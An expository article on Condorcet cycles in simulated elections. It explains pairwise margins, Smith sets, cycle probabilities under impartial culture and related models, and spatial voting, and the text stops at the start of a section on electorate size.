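# Condorcet cycles in simulated elections and why Condorcet voting methods usually elect the same candidate

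## Head-to-head majorities, Condorcet winners and cycles

When voters rank the candidates, their ballots determine the result of every two-way contest, because one can count how many voters ranked one candidate above the other. A Condorcet cycle is a set of candidates whose two-way results run in a circle: a majority prefers A to B, a majority prefers B to C, and a majority prefers C to A. Ties aside, only a cycle can prevent some candidate from beating every rival. Condorcet methods all elect the candidate who beats every rival, and differ only in what they do when there isn't one. Simulated elections, in which a computer draws the ballots, are one way to learn how often that happens and how often the choice among these methods changes who wins.

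Three voters are enough to produce a cycle.

| Voter | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

Voters 1 and 3 rank A above B, so A beats B by 2 to 1. Voters 1 and 2 rank B above C, so B beats C by 2 to 1. Voters 2 and 3 rank C above A, so C beats A by 2 to 1. Every voter has a consistent ranking, but the majority preferences form a cycle because each majority consists of a different pair of voters.

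In a three-candidate cycle, the weakest majority cannot exceed two thirds of the voters. Each voter with a consistent ranking can agree with at most two of the three links (A over B, B over C, C over A), since agreeing with all three would put A above itself. The example above reaches this limit exactly.

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published a 60-voter example of a cycle in 1785, which appears in English in Barnett's *The French Connection* (2021). About five centuries earlier, the Majorcan philosopher Ramon Llull had proposed filling church offices by comparing candidates in pairs. McLean, Lorrey and Colomer infer in *Social Choice in Medieval Europe* that he did not discover cycles, based on his later, shortened procedure.

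Condorcet's 60 ballots are 23 for ABC, 17 for BCA, 2 for BAC, 10 for CAB and 8 for CBA. A beats B by 33 to 27, B beats C by 42 to 18, and C beats A by 35 to 25. Some of these majorities are much larger than others, and a voting method can use that difference to pick a winner. This is not possible in the three-voter example, where the ballots are symmetrical and favour no candidate.

### Margins and the Condorcet winner

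A ranked ballot lists the candidates in order of preference. The head-to-head margin of X over Y is the number of voters ranking X above Y minus the number ranking Y above X:

Margin(X, Y) = #(X above Y) − #(Y above X)

X beats Y when this number is positive, and Margin(Y, X) is the same number with the sign reversed. *The incompatibility of the Condorcet winner and loser criteria with positive involvement* (2026) represents the margins as a margin graph, which has an arrow from X to Y, labeled with the margin, wherever X beats Y. A cycle is a closed loop of arrows in this graph.

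Many real ballots are truncated, leaving some candidates unranked. The usual convention, which Holliday's *Axiomatizations of a simple Condorcet voting method* (2025) follows, is to treat the unranked candidates as tied at the bottom. A ballot listing only B in a four-candidate race then counts for B against each of the other three but doesn't affect the contests among them. X can therefore beat Y with support from less than half the electorate. If 40 of 100 voters rank X above Y, 35 rank Y above X and 25 rank neither, X wins by a margin of 5.

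A Condorcet winner is a candidate who beats every other candidate head-to-head. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* gives an example with 21 voters: 3 vote ABCD, 5 vote ACBD, 7 vote BDCA and 6 vote CBDA. Each row below shows a candidate's margins against the candidates at the head of the columns.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | | −5 | −5 | −5 |
| B | +5 | | −1 | +21 |
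| C | +5 | +1 | | +7 |
| D | +5 | −21 | −7 | |

Every number in C's row is positive, so C is the Condorcet winner, although only 6 voters put C first. A has the most first places (8) but loses to every other candidate head-to-head. Other methods elect different candidates from the same ballots. Plurality, which counts only first places, elects A. Instant runoff repeatedly eliminates the candidate with the fewest first places until one has a majority. Here it removes D, then C, and B wins with 13 of the 21 votes. The Borda count, which gives a candidate one point for every rival ranked below them on each ballot, also elects B, by 44 points to C's 38.

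A voting method is Condorcet-consistent, or a Condorcet method, if it elects only the Condorcet winner whenever there is one. Plurality, instant runoff and the Borda count all fail to do this on these 21 ballots. Minimax does it in every election that has a Condorcet winner, because it elects the candidate whose worst head-to-head defeat is smallest, and a Condorcet winner has no defeats. People still disagree about whether a Condorcet winner should always win. Defenders of the Borda count can point out that B loses to C by only one vote here and beats D on every ballot.

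When no candidate beats every other, theorists turn to the Smith set, the smallest nonempty group of candidates who each beat everyone outside the group. *An impossibility theorem concerning positive involvement in voting* (2024) credits this definition to a 1973 paper by Smith. Such a group always exists, since the full list of candidates qualifies trivially. If there is a Condorcet winner, the Smith set contains only that candidate. In the three-voter example, it contains all three candidates.

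The Smith set can also exclude the candidate with the most first-place votes. Suppose 40 of 100 voters rank DABC, 35 rank BCAD and 25 rank CABD. A beats B by 65 to 35, B beats C by 75 to 25, and C beats A by 60 to 40, which makes a cycle. D has the most first-place votes but loses to each of the others by 60 to 40, so the Smith set is A, B and C.

### A cycle somewhere, or no Condorcet winner

Whether an election's majorities contain a cycle and whether it has a Condorcet winner are different questions, but people often confuse them. With three candidates and no ties, though, there is a Condorcet winner exactly when there is no cycle. The three contests have eight possible patterns of results. Six put the candidates in a straight order, and the other two are cycles, one in each direction, in which every candidate loses once.

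With four candidates, an election can contain a cycle and still have a Condorcet winner. Suppose three voters rank the candidates BACD, CADB and DABC. B beats C, C beats D and D beats B, each by 2 to 1. But A, whom every voter ranks second, also beats each of the other three by 2 to 1, so every Condorcet method elects A. The cycle among B, C and D could affect who comes second, but not who wins. Condorcet had already noticed this possibility. Barnett reproduces his list of six majorities with the same pattern, along with a five-candidate list in which A beats everyone, B beats everyone but A, and the other three form a cycle.

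Such patterns are not freaks of construction. Four candidates make six contests, which without ties can fall out in 64 ways. A Condorcet winner exists in 32 of them: there are four choices of winner, and for each choice eight patterns among the remaining three candidates. In 8 of those 32 the remaining three form a cycle. Only 24 of the 64 patterns are free of cycles altogether, so of the 40 patterns with a cycle, a fifth have a Condorcet winner anyway. (These are counts of patterns and not probabilities, because some patterns are far likelier than others under any sensible account of how people vote.)

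If no pair of candidates is tied and there is no Condorcet winner, there must be a cycle. Every candidate then loses to somebody, so from any candidate we can move to one who beats them, then to one who beats that one, and so on. Because the number of candidates is finite, this sequence must eventually return to an earlier candidate, which completes a cycle. The cycles that can affect the winner are therefore those at the top, inside a Smith set of three or more candidates. The proportion of elections with a cycle is always at least as large as the proportion with no Condorcet winner, and with four or more candidates it is usually larger. Two studies of the same model can thus report different rates if one counts all elections with a cycle and the other counts only those without a Condorcet winner.

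### Ties and odd numbers of voters

A tie can also leave an election without a Condorcet winner, even when there is no cycle. If one voter ranks ABC and another ranks BAC, A and B tie at one vote each and both beat C. Neither beats every rival, and the Smith set is A and B. Without ties, the Smith set cannot have exactly two members, because one would beat the other and be the Condorcet winner.

An odd number of voters prevents ties, as long as every voter ranks every candidate. Each complete ballot adds either +1 or −1 to a given margin, so the margin is odd when the number of voters is odd and even when it is even. A tie is a margin of zero, which is even. *Split Cycle* (2020), a paper proposing another Condorcet method, defines a margin graph so that the margins are either all even or all odd, and a pair can tie only if they are even. In the examples above, the 21-voter election has margins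 of 1, 5, 7 and 21, and Condorcet's 60-voter election has margins of 6, 10 and 24. Simulations often use 25, 101 or 201 voters instead of a round number for this reason. When there are no ties, an election lacks a Condorcet winner only if there is a cycle.

An odd number of voters doesn't rule out ties if some ballots are truncated, because a ballot that ranks neither of two candidates adds 0 to their margin. If three voters rank ABC, BAC and C alone, for example, A and B tie. Abstention has the same effect. Llull wanted an odd number of electors in his convent elections and set it at seven, but electors could also stand as candidates, and nobody voted in a comparison involving themselves. Hägele and Pukelsheim (2001) note in *Llull's Writings on Electoral Systems* that a contest between an elector and an outsider therefore left six voters, who could split three to three.

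Holliday calls exact head-to-head ties possible but extremely unlikely in large political elections and leaves them out of his analysis. But in a simulation with a few dozen voters, they are common enough to distort the results, so a reader should check how its designers handled them.

### What a simulation does

Holliday cites McGarvey's 1953 theorem that for any set of tie-free head-to-head results, however circular, some collection of ranked ballots produces exactly those results. *Split Cycle* gives the corresponding result for any set of margins that are all odd or all even, with zeros allowed in the even case. These results show that cycles are possible, but not how common they are. That depends on which ballots voters are likely to cast, so a simulation has to start from an assumption about this.

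To simulate elections, a researcher fixes the number of voters and candidates and chooses a model, which is a rule for drawing ballots at random. In each trial, the researcher draws one ballot for each voter, tallies every pair of candidates, and looks for a candidate who wins every contest. With n candidates there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so 3 for three candidates and 45 for ten. The researcher then applies each voting method to the same ballots and records whom it elects. This is repeated with new ballots many thousands of times. The proportion of trials without a Condorcet winner estimates the probability that an election under the model has none.

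The random error in such an estimate is usually small. If the true rate is 10 percent, 10,000 trials give a standard error of about 0.3 percentage points. More trials reduce this error, but they don't make the model more like a real electorate. The choice of model is a much larger source of doubt, because different kinds of model give very different rates. Some have each voter pick a ranking at random, while others give voters and candidates positions and have voters prefer candidates closer to them.

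The same procedure can compare methods with one another. *An Analysis of Random Elections with Large Numbers of Voters* (2020) mentions measuring how often a method chooses a unique winner or how often it deviates from another method. When people say that two Condorcet methods behave alike in simulations, they mean that the methods elect the same candidate in nearly every trial. Such methods can still differ in how they order the losers, or in how they respond when a candidate withdraws or a group of voters stays home.

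Part of the agreement follows from the definitions alone. Two Condorcet methods cannot disagree when there is a Condorcet winner, so they disagree at most as often as a Condorcet winner is missing, and the full rate is a product:

P(different winners) = P(no Condorcet winner) × P(different winners, given no Condorcet winner)

Suppose, for illustration, that 10 elections in 100 have no Condorcet winner and that two Condorcet methods choose differently in a fifth of those. They then elect the same candidate in 98 elections out of 100. A high overall rate of agreement may therefore be a poor measure of how similar two methods are when a cycle occurs. A study that reports only the overall rate leaves out the second factor, which measures how often the methods differ when there is no Condorcet winner.

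Any method that treats all voters and all candidates equally must produce a three-way tie in the three-voter cycle, and the tie must then be broken by drawing lots. If a simulation draws separately for each method, two identical methods will appear to disagree in two thirds of such cases. Designers avoid this by using the same draw for every method, comparing the full sets of tied winners, or making the electorate large enough that exact ties hardly ever occur.

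## Cycles when voters rank at random

Under impartial culture, the simplest rule for drawing ballots, each voter independently picks one of the possible rankings, all with equal probability. Three candidates have six rankings, so a voter picks each with probability 1/6. Four candidates have 24 rankings, and m candidates have m! (the product of the whole numbers from 1 to m). Nobody expects a real electorate to behave this way, but theorists keep using the model because they can calculate with it, often exactly, and because many of them regard its cycle rate as a ceiling on what real elections could produce.

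Three voters ranking three candidates can fill in their ballots in 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 ways. A cycle occurs only when they cast one ballot each of ABC, BCA and CAB, or one each of ACB, CBA and BAC, which produce a cycle in the opposite direction. The voters can divide either set among themselves in six ways, so 12 of the 216 elections, or 5.56 percent, have cycles.

*Computations of volumes and Ehrhart series in four candidates elections* (2017) defines impartial anonymous culture as a model in which every possible tally is equally likely. A tally lists how many voters chose each ranking. With three voters and six possible rankings, there are 56 tallies, of which two are cycles, so the cycle rate is 2/56, or 3.57 percent. This is lower than the rate under impartial culture because impartial anonymous culture gives lopsided elections more weight. Under impartial culture, a tally of one ABC, one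 BCA and one CAB is six times as likely as a tally of three ABCs, because six assignments of ballots to voters produce the first and only one produces the second.

Voters in the anonymous model are not independent. If the first ballot is ABC, the chance that the second is also ABC rises from 1/6 to 2/7. In a large electorate, each of the six rankings gets very nearly a sixth of the votes under impartial culture. Under impartial anonymous culture, the shares still vary randomly from one election to the next, and it is not unusual for 60 percent of voters to share one ranking.

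### Where 8.77 percent comes from

With three candidates, the cycle rate under impartial culture approaches 8.77 percent as the electorate grows. The calculation starts with how much each ballot adds to the margins of A over B, B over C, and C over A.

| Ballot | A over B | B over C | C over A |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABC | +1 | +1 | −1 |
| ACB | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| BAC | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| BCA | −1 | +1 | +1 |
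| CAB | +1 | −1 | +1 |
| CBA | −1 | −1 | +1 |

Each column averages zero, so every contest is tied on average, but the columns are not independent. Multiplying the first two columns row by row gives +1, −1, −1, −1, −1 and +1, which average −1/3. The other two pairs of columns give the same average. Since every entry is +1 or −1, each column has variance 1, so the correlation between any two of the margins is −1/3.

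With n voters, each margin is a sum of n independent entries. By the central limit theorem, the three margins divided by √n approach a joint normal distribution with mean 0, variance 1 and pairwise correlation −1/3. A cycle occurs when all three are positive or all three are negative.

The probability q that two of the margins are both positive can be calculated geometrically. Two normal variables with correlation ρ can be represented as the projections of a random point in the plane onto two directions, where the point's distribution is circularly symmetric and the cosine of the angle between the directions is ρ. The points with both projections positive fill a wedge. Because of the symmetry, the probability of landing in the wedge is its angle divided by a full turn, which is 1/4 + arcsin(ρ)/(2π). For ρ = −1/3, the wedge is 70.5 degrees wide and q is 0.1959.

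Now let p be the chance that all three margins are positive. Reversing every ballot flips all three signs, and reversed ballots are just as likely as the originals, so the chance that all three are negative is also p. We can also calculate the chance that none is positive by inclusion and exclusion: start from 1, subtract the three chances of 1/2, add back the three chances q, and subtract p. So

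p = 1 − 3/2 + 3q − p

and therefore 2p = 3q − 1/2. Putting in the formula for q gives

p = 1/8 + (3/(4π))·arcsin(−1/3) ≈ 0.0439

Doubling this probability to include the cycle in the opposite direction gives 0.0877. The French mathematician Georges-Théodule Guilbaud first obtained this limit in 1952 by a different method. Niemi and Weisberg, and separately Garman and Kamien, used the normal approximation in 1968.

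If each contest were a separate coin flip, a cycle would occur 25 percent of the time, because two of the eight possible patterns of results are cycles. The formula gives the same result, since p is 1/8 when the correlation is zero. Cycles are rarer under impartial culture because each voter's ranking must be consistent. A consistent ranking agrees with one or two of the three links of the circle, never all or none, so every row of the table adds up to +1 or −1. A cycle needs all three margins to have the same sign, which is less likely under this restriction. Three independent coin flips per voter would give the sum of the margins a variance of 3n, but under impartial culture the variance is only n. If the correlation were −1/2, the three margins would always add to zero and cycles would be impossible.

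### More candidates and more voters

With more than three candidates, the easier quantity to calculate is the chance that a particular candidate, say A, beats every rival. A's margins over B and over C have a correlation of +1/3: a ballot that puts A first helps A in both contests, and one that puts A last hurts in both. One can therefore treat A's contests as sharing a common ingredient, which is how high the voters happened to place A overall, and as independent once that is fixed. This leads to a single integral, which Caizergues, Durand and colleagues (2025), in *Probability of a Condorcet Winner for Large Electorates*, credit to Robert May's work of 1971:

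P(A is the Condorcet winner) → (1/√π) ∫ e^(−u²) (1 − Φ(u))^(m−1) du

The integral runs over all real u, the common ingredient, and Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. At most one candidate can be a Condorcet winner, so multiplying by m gives the chance that there is one. The table combines those limits with exact values for small electorates that *An Analysis of Random Elections with Large Numbers of Voters* collects from earlier work. All figures are percentages. The last column is m/2^(m−1), the rate that independent coin flips would give.

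| Candidates | 3 voters | 15 voters | Limit, many voters | Coin flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 94.4 | 91.8 | 91.23 | 75.0 |
| 4 | 88.9 | 83.6 | 82.45 | 50.0 |
| 5 | 84.0 | 76.5 | 74.87 | 31.3 |
| 6 | 79.8 | 70.5 | 68.48 | 18.8 |
| 7 | 76.1 | 65.4 | 63.08 | 10.9 |
| 8 | 72.9 | – | 58.49 | 6.3 |
| 9 | – | – | 54.55 | 3.5 |
| 10 | – | – | 51.13 | 2.0 |

The number of candidates matters far more than the number of voters. Going from three candidates to ten raises the share of elections without a Condorcet winner from about 9 percent to about 49 percent. Going from 15 voters to infinitely many raises it by about half a point with three candidates and by a little over two points with seven. With three candidates, the rate is already 8.69 percent at 101 voters. The rate does not fall as the electorate grows because the typical margin grows only in proportion to the square root of the number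 of voters, so adding voters does not make the pairwise results more decisive.

Going from three candidates to four exactly doubles the chance of having no Condorcet winner, from 8.77 to 17.55 percent in the limit of many voters and from 5.56 to 11.11 percent with three voters. The proof applies the same inclusion-exclusion argument as before to A's three contests.

Jerry Kelly conjectured in 1974 that the chance of a Condorcet winner falls whenever an election gains voters or candidates. *Kelly's conjectures on Condorcet winner probabilities for odd electorates* (2026) proves that when the number of voters is odd, adding two voters or one candidate strictly lowers the chance.

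Electorates with an even number of voters behave differently because of ties. Caizergues and colleagues encode one voter's possible ballots as a polynomial, raise it to the power n for n voters, and read the probabilities off its coefficients, which gives the speed of convergence as well as the limit. The correction of order 1/√n is exactly zero when n is odd, so small odd electorates are already close to the limit. When n is even, the correction is negative. With three candidates, it lowers the chance that some candidate is a Condorcet winner by about 1.2/√n, so that chance is near 80 percent with 100 voters and 91 percent with 101. Nearly all of the difference comes from elections with a tie at the top. A simulation that uses 100 voters and counts every election without a Condorcet winner as a cycle would roughly double the true cycle rate.

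The table suggests that a Condorcet winner becomes rare when there are very many candidates, and two recent results show how fast. Sauermann (2022), in *On the probability of a Condorcet winner*, fixed the number of voters at 2k − 1 and let the number of candidates m grow. She started by having each voter give each candidate a random number between 0 and 1 and rank the candidates by those numbers, which produces exactly impartial culture. Given A's numbers, A's contests with different rivals are independent, as in May's integral. As m grows, the chance of a Condorcet winner shrinks in proportion to m^(−(k−1)/k). For three voters, a case May had already solved, the chance is about 2.78/√m when m is large, so quadrupling the number of candidates halves it. For five voters the exponent is −2/3, and it approaches −1 as the number of voters rises.

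In *On likelihood of a Condorcet winner*, Pittel (2025) lets the numbers of voters and candidates both grow. When the number of voters is much larger than the fourth power of the number of candidates, m, the limiting integral still approximates the chance of a Condorcet winner well, and that chance is at most of order √(log m)·log log m / m. This is close to m^−1, the power that Sauermann's formula approaches. These results matter little for an ordinary election, because a Condorcet winner still exists about half the time with ten candidates. They matter more when a handful of people choose among hundreds of options, as in Sauermann's example of friends picking a holiday rental.

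### Why cyclic margins are unlikely

*An Analysis of Random Elections with Large Numbers of Voters*, by the mathematician Matthew Harrison-Trainor, studies which sets of margins are likely. The analysis splits any set of margins into two parts.

The first is an ordering part. Give each candidate a score equal to the sum of that candidate's margins divided by the number of candidates, and let each margin in the ordering part be the difference between two scores. Whatever is left over is the cyclic part, in which every candidate's gains and losses cancel. Condorcet's 60-voter election, with A over B by 6, B over C by 24 and C over A by 10, splits like this:

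| | A over B | B over C | C over A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordering part | −7.33 | +10.67 | −3.33 |
| Cyclic part | +13.33 | +13.33 | +13.33 |
| Actual margin | +6 | +24 | +10 |

The ordering part alone would rank B first, A second and C third. The cyclic part adds the same amount to each link of the circle, which is enough here to reverse two of the three results.

Under impartial culture with many voters, the two parts are independent and have very different spreads. In any direction within the cyclic part the variance per voter is 1/3, and in any direction within the ordering part it is (m + 1)/3. (The theorem as printed has both values at a quarter of this size, but its proof gives these, and the ratio is the same.) The relative likelihood of a set of margins is therefore proportional to

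exp( −(3/2)·c²/n − (3/(2(m + 1)))·s²/n )

where c² is the sum of the squared margins in the cyclic part and s² the same sum for the ordering part. For a given overall size of margins, moving some of that size from the ordering part to the cyclic part always lowers the likelihood. This is the precise meaning of the claim that the more cyclic a set of margins is, the less likely it is to arise.

In an electorate of 10,000, the formula makes a perfectly even cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A by 100 votes each, about 29 times less likely than a result with no cyclic part and margins of the same overall size. In that second result, A beats C by about 141 votes, while A beats B and B beats C by about 71 each. When the margins are half as large, the ratio is only about 2.3, which is why the cycles that occur under this model tend to be narrow.

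Although cyclic margins are unlikely, cycles become common as candidates are added because the cyclic part of the margins takes more numbers to describe. It takes one number with three candidates and 36 with ten, while the ordering part takes two and nine. The cyclic part's expected share of the squared margins is (m − 2)/(3m) for m candidates, which is 11 percent for three and 27 percent for ten, and never reaches a third. If each pairwise choice were an independent coin flip, the share would be three times as large.

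The same tendency toward order appears if we ignore the margins and look only at who wins each pairwise contest. Four candidates have 64 possible patterns of pairwise winners, which fall into four types. If coin flips decided the contests, each pattern would occur 1.56 percent of the time.

| Number of wins for the four candidates | Patterns of this type | Chance of each pattern | Chance of the type |
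|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 2, 1, 0 (no cycle) | 24 | 3.08% | 73.95% |
| 3, 1, 1, 1 (a Condorcet winner above a cycle) | 8 | 1.06% | 8.50% |
| 2, 2, 2, 0 (a cycle above a candidate who loses to all) | 8 | 1.06% | 8.50% |
| 2, 2, 1, 1 (a cycle through all four) | 24 | 0.38% | 9.05% |

The last two rows are the elections without a Condorcet winner, 17.55 percent in all. Adding the second row gives all elections with a cycle anywhere, 26.05 percent. With five candidates, about 25 percent of elections have no Condorcet winner and about 47 percent have a cycle.

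Harrison-Trainor conjectures that one pattern is more likely than another if the squares of its candidates' numbers of wins add up to a larger total. The totals for the four rows are 14, 12, 12 and 10. Numerical calculations confirm the rule for three, four and five candidates. With five candidates, any given straight order is about 76 times as likely as a given pattern in which everyone wins twice. For more than five candidates, the conjecture rests on geometric intuition about volumes in many dimensions, and few exact formulas exist.

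The normal distribution gives some weight to every region, so every pattern of wins, with its margins in any order of size, still has a positive chance however many voters there are. An odd result that depends only on the pattern of wins and the order of the margins, such as Minimax electing a candidate who loses every contest, can therefore still happen in arbitrarily large random electorates.

The normal approximation also speeds up simulation. A program can draw the margins directly, as correlated normal variables, instead of drawing thousands of ballots and tallying them, so the computing time no longer depends on the number of voters. Harrison-Trainor used this to generate a million elections with 20 candidates, among other sizes, in a day or two of computing. It works for any method that uses only the margins, such as Minimax, but not for instant runoff, which requires the ballots.

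### The anonymous and maximal models

For three candidates and a large electorate, impartial anonymous culture gives a cycle rate of 1/16, or 6.25 percent. *Condorcet's paradox under the maximal culture condition* (Gehrlein and Lepelley, 1997) defines a third model, the maximal culture condition. It fixes a whole number L and draws the number of voters for each ranking separately, with every value from 0 to L equally likely, so the total number of voters varies between elections. As L grows, the cycle rate approaches 11/120, or 9.17 percent, which is higher than the rate under impartial culture.

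All three rates come out of one small piece of algebra. A ballot of ABC and a ballot of CBA cancel in every contest, so only the surplus of one over the other counts. Let x be the number of ABC ballots minus the number of CBA ballots, let y be BCA minus ACB, and let z be CAB minus BAC. Then the margins are

A over B = x − y + z
B over C = x + y − z
C over A = −x + y + z

All three margins are positive exactly when x, y and z could be the side lengths of a triangle, meaning that each is positive and smaller than the sum of the other two. The opposite cycle occurs when −x, −y and −z meet the same condition. In Condorcet's 60-voter election, x, y and z are 15, 17 and 8, which meet the condition.

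In a large electorate, each model makes x, y and z symmetric around zero and, apart from a common scale that does not affect the result, independent. They share a sign a quarter of the time in every model. What varies is the chance that the three sizes form a triangle:

- Under impartial culture the sizes follow a normal curve, and they form a triangle 35.1 percent of the time. A quarter of that is 8.77 percent.
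- Under impartial anonymous culture the sizes follow an exponential distribution, in which one surplus often dwarfs the others. The chance that a particular one exceeds the other two combined is exactly 1/4, and only one of them can do so, which leaves 1/4 for a triangle and 1/16 for a cycle.
- Under the maximal culture condition no ranking can have more than L voters, so a runaway surplus is less common. The chance of a triangle is 11/30, and a quarter of that is 11/120.

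Cycles are more common in models that produce surpluses of similar size, and less common in models where one bloc of voters tends to dominate.

As candidates are added, the two best-known models give nearly the same chance of a Condorcet winner. For five candidates, *Computations of volumes in five candidates elections* (2021) gives an exact fraction, equal to 75.26 percent, under impartial anonymous culture, compared with 74.87 percent under impartial culture. Five candidates can be ranked in 120 ways, so each margin adds up 120 random shares, and sums of that many independent terms are close to normal whatever the distribution of each term. The anonymous model therefore produces nearly the same relations between margins as impartial culture, though its margins are far larger.

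### Is impartial culture the worst case?

Textbooks often call impartial culture the worst case for cycles, and a theorem in *The impartial culture maximizes the probability of majority cycles* (Tsetlin, Regenwetter and Grofman, 2003) supports them. The theorem covers three-candidate elections in which voters draw their ballots independently from one fixed distribution, called a culture. Ballots may contain ties. The culture's own majority preferences must be transitive, meaning that if a voter is at least as likely to prefer A to B as B to A, and at least as likely to prefer B to C as C to B, then the voter is also at least as likely to prefer A to C as C to A. As the number of voters goes to infinity, no such culture has a higher cycle rate than impartial culture.

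The proof has two steps. Suppose first that some contest is not an exact tie in the culture. Transitivity then forces a second untied contest, and between them they block both circles, because a large enough sample reproduces any real majority. The cycle rate falls to zero. Only cultures with three exact ties are left. For these, if every ballot is a complete ranking, the limiting cycle rate is

1/4 − (1/(2π))·(arcsin x₁ + arcsin x₂ + arcsin x₃)

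Here x₁, x₂ and x₃ are the correlations, one for each candidate, between that candidate's results against the two rivals. They always add up to 1. The sum of the arcsines is smallest when all three correlations equal 1/3, as they do under impartial culture. A culture split evenly between ABC and CBA also has three exact ties, but its correlations are 1, 1 and −1, and its cycle rate is zero.

When a study makes random ballots "more realistic" and finds fewer cycles, the lower rate is not evidence that the new ballots resemble those of real voters, because any departure from impartial culture that meets the theorem's condition lowers the rate. Tsetlin and colleagues discuss simulations in which Jones and colleagues (1995) let voters rank candidates as tied. With 1,000,001 voters and three candidates, the cycle rate fell from 8.8 to 5.6 percent. The theorem also shows that the 8.77 percent rate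 is a special case. If every contest in a transitive culture has a margin of at least 10 percent of the voters, a sample of 951 voters keeps the chance of a cycle among three candidates to about 0.3 percent.

Each of the theorem's conditions is necessary, and dropping any one can produce a cycle rate above 8.77 percent.

The first is the infinite electorate. Suppose 50.2 percent of a culture ranks ABC, 24.9 percent BCA and 24.9 percent CAB, an example based on a method in the same paper. A beats B and B beats C by about three to one, and A beats C by 50.2 to 49.8, so the culture is transitive with A on top. In a sample of 1,001 voters, chance reverses the A–C result about 45 percent of the time, and each reversal completes a cycle. With 1,000,001 voters, a reversal happens about 3 times in 100,000. For any fixed number of voters, there are transitive cultures with cycle rates arbitrarily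 close to one half.

Whether a culture's pairwise preferences are transitive matters even more. If each voter picks ABC, BCA or CAB with equal chance, voters on average prefer A to B, B to C and C to A by two to one, as in the three-voter example. With three voters the cycle rate is 2/9, four times the rate under impartial culture. With 101 voters, fewer than one election in a thousand has a Condorcet winner, since a candidate can win only if more than half the voters pick the same ranking. Sauermann extended this culture to any number of candidates by giving equal chances to all rotations of a single ranking, and proved that it gives the lowest possible chance of a Condorcet winner for every odd number of voters. That result refutes a claim by William Gehrlein, a leading researcher on the subject, that cycles are most likely when preferences are balanced between every pair of candidates.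 The rotation culture is not balanced in this way, since with ten candidates an average of nine voters in ten prefer the first candidate to the second.

The theorem does not cover the 9.17 percent cycle rate under the maximal culture condition because that model has no fixed culture. Each election draws its own shares for the six rankings, and those shares determine the result. In 11 of every 120 draws, the shares are themselves cyclic. Applying the theorem's condition would discard exactly those draws, and almost every remaining one has a clear Condorcet winner. Impartial anonymous culture has no fixed culture either, so the theorem does not imply its lower rate of 6.25 percent.

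The worst-case result is only conjectured to hold for more than three candidates. Tsetlin and colleagues argue that a culture with the most cycles should make every pair of candidates tie, have the highest possible cycle rate in each group of three, and treat all candidates alike, which together point to impartial culture. The second condition is the weakest part of the argument, because the chance of a cycle somewhere also depends on how often cycles in different groups of three occur in the same election. A culture could in principle have a slightly lower cycle rate in each group but more elections with at least one cycle, because its cycles overlap less.

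## Cycles when voters and candidates have positions

In politics, a voter's first choice usually helps predict their second, since a voter who puts one left-wing candidate first is likely to put another second. Impartial culture has no such pattern, but spatial models reproduce it by giving every voter and candidate a position. The position is a point on a line from left to right if there is one issue, or a point in a plane if there are two. Each voter ranks the candidates from nearest to farthest. Cycles are much rarer in these models than under impartial culture, and in most of them cycles become even rarer as the number of voters grows.

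### One dimension: the median voter theorem

Suppose five voters stand at 1, 2, 5, 7 and 9 on a line, and three candidates stand at 3 (A), 6 (B) and 10 (C). Each voter prefers the closer candidate, so the midpoint between two candidates separates their supporters. The midpoint between A and B is 4.5, so B beats A by 3 to 2. The midpoint between B and C is 8, so B beats C by 4 to 1. The midpoint between A and C is 6.5, so A beats C by 3 to 2. The majority ranking is B, A, C, which matches the ranking of the median voter, who stands at 5 and is 1 away from B, 2 from A and 5 from C.

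The same thing happens with any odd number of voters. Suppose X is to the left of Y and the median voter is nearer to X. The median voter and everyone farther left are then to the left of the halfway point between X and Y, so they all prefer X. They make up more than half the electorate, so X wins. If the median voter is nearer to Y, the same argument shows that Y wins. The majority therefore agrees with the median voter in every contest. Because the median voter has a consistent ranking, the majorities cannot form a cycle, and the median voter's favourite is the Condorcet winner. With an even number of voters, there are two middle voters, and any two candidates they rank in opposite orders are tied.

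The economist Duncan Black published this result, the median voter theorem, in 1948. His version doesn't need distances, only single-peaked preferences. Preferences are single-peaked if all voters see the candidates in the same order along a line and, on each side of their favourite, like candidates less the farther away they are. This excludes some rankings, as *Can Ranked-Choice Voting Elect the Least Popular Candidate?* (McCune and Wilson, 2026) points out. If the order is A, B, C, nobody can vote ACB or CAB, because nobody puts the middle candidate last. In the three-voter cycle of ABC, BCA and CAB, each candidate comes last on one ballot, so one voter breaks the rule whichever candidate is in the middle.

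### Two dimensions

The guarantee no longer holds when there are two issues. Candidate A is at (0, 0), B at (6, 0) and C at (0, 6), where the first number might be a position on taxes and the second a position on immigration. The table gives each voter's squared distance to each candidate, which ranks the candidates in the same order as distance.

| Voter's position | To A | To B | To C | Ballot |
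|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 25 | 37 | ABC |
| (6, 4) | 52 | 16 | 40 | BCA |
| (0, 5) | 25 | 61 | 1 | CAB |

This is the three-voter cycle again. In a plane, the boundary between two candidates' supporters is the perpendicular bisector, the line of points equally far from both candidates. The three bisectors run in different directions, and which voter is in the middle depends on the direction. The voter at (1, 0) is the median in the contests between A and B and between B and C, but the voter at (6, 4) is the median in the contest between A and C. Because different voters decide different contests, the results need not form a single ranking.

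Pairwise majority results cannot form a cycle if the electorate is symmetric enough. *Radial Symmetry Does Not Preclude Condorcet Cycles* (Potthoff, 2022) gives a short proof for an infinite electorate, building on a condition that Charles Plott introduced in 1967. Suppose there is a central point M such that every straight line through M has half the voters on each side, as in a normal distribution centred on M. If candidate G is nearer to M than candidate H is, then M lies on G's side of their perpendicular bisector. A second line through M, parallel to the bisector, splits the electorate in half. The half on the side away from H prefers G, and so do the voters in the strip between the two lines, so G wins with half the electorate plus the strip.

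The candidate nearer to M therefore wins every contest, and the majority ranks all the candidates by their distance from M. Such a ranking cannot contain a cycle, even if no candidate stands at M. Potthoff notes that M can even lie in a region with no voters. An electorate split into two equal camps that mirror each other through M also meets the condition, so polarisation alone does not produce cycles in an infinite electorate. But Potthoff describes such exact symmetry as rare or nonexistent in practice.

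### Why the rate falls as the electorate grows

A random sample from a symmetric distribution is not perfectly symmetric, so in a finite electorate the candidate farther from the centre sometimes wins by chance. How often this happens depends on the sampling noise and the nearer candidate's expected lead.

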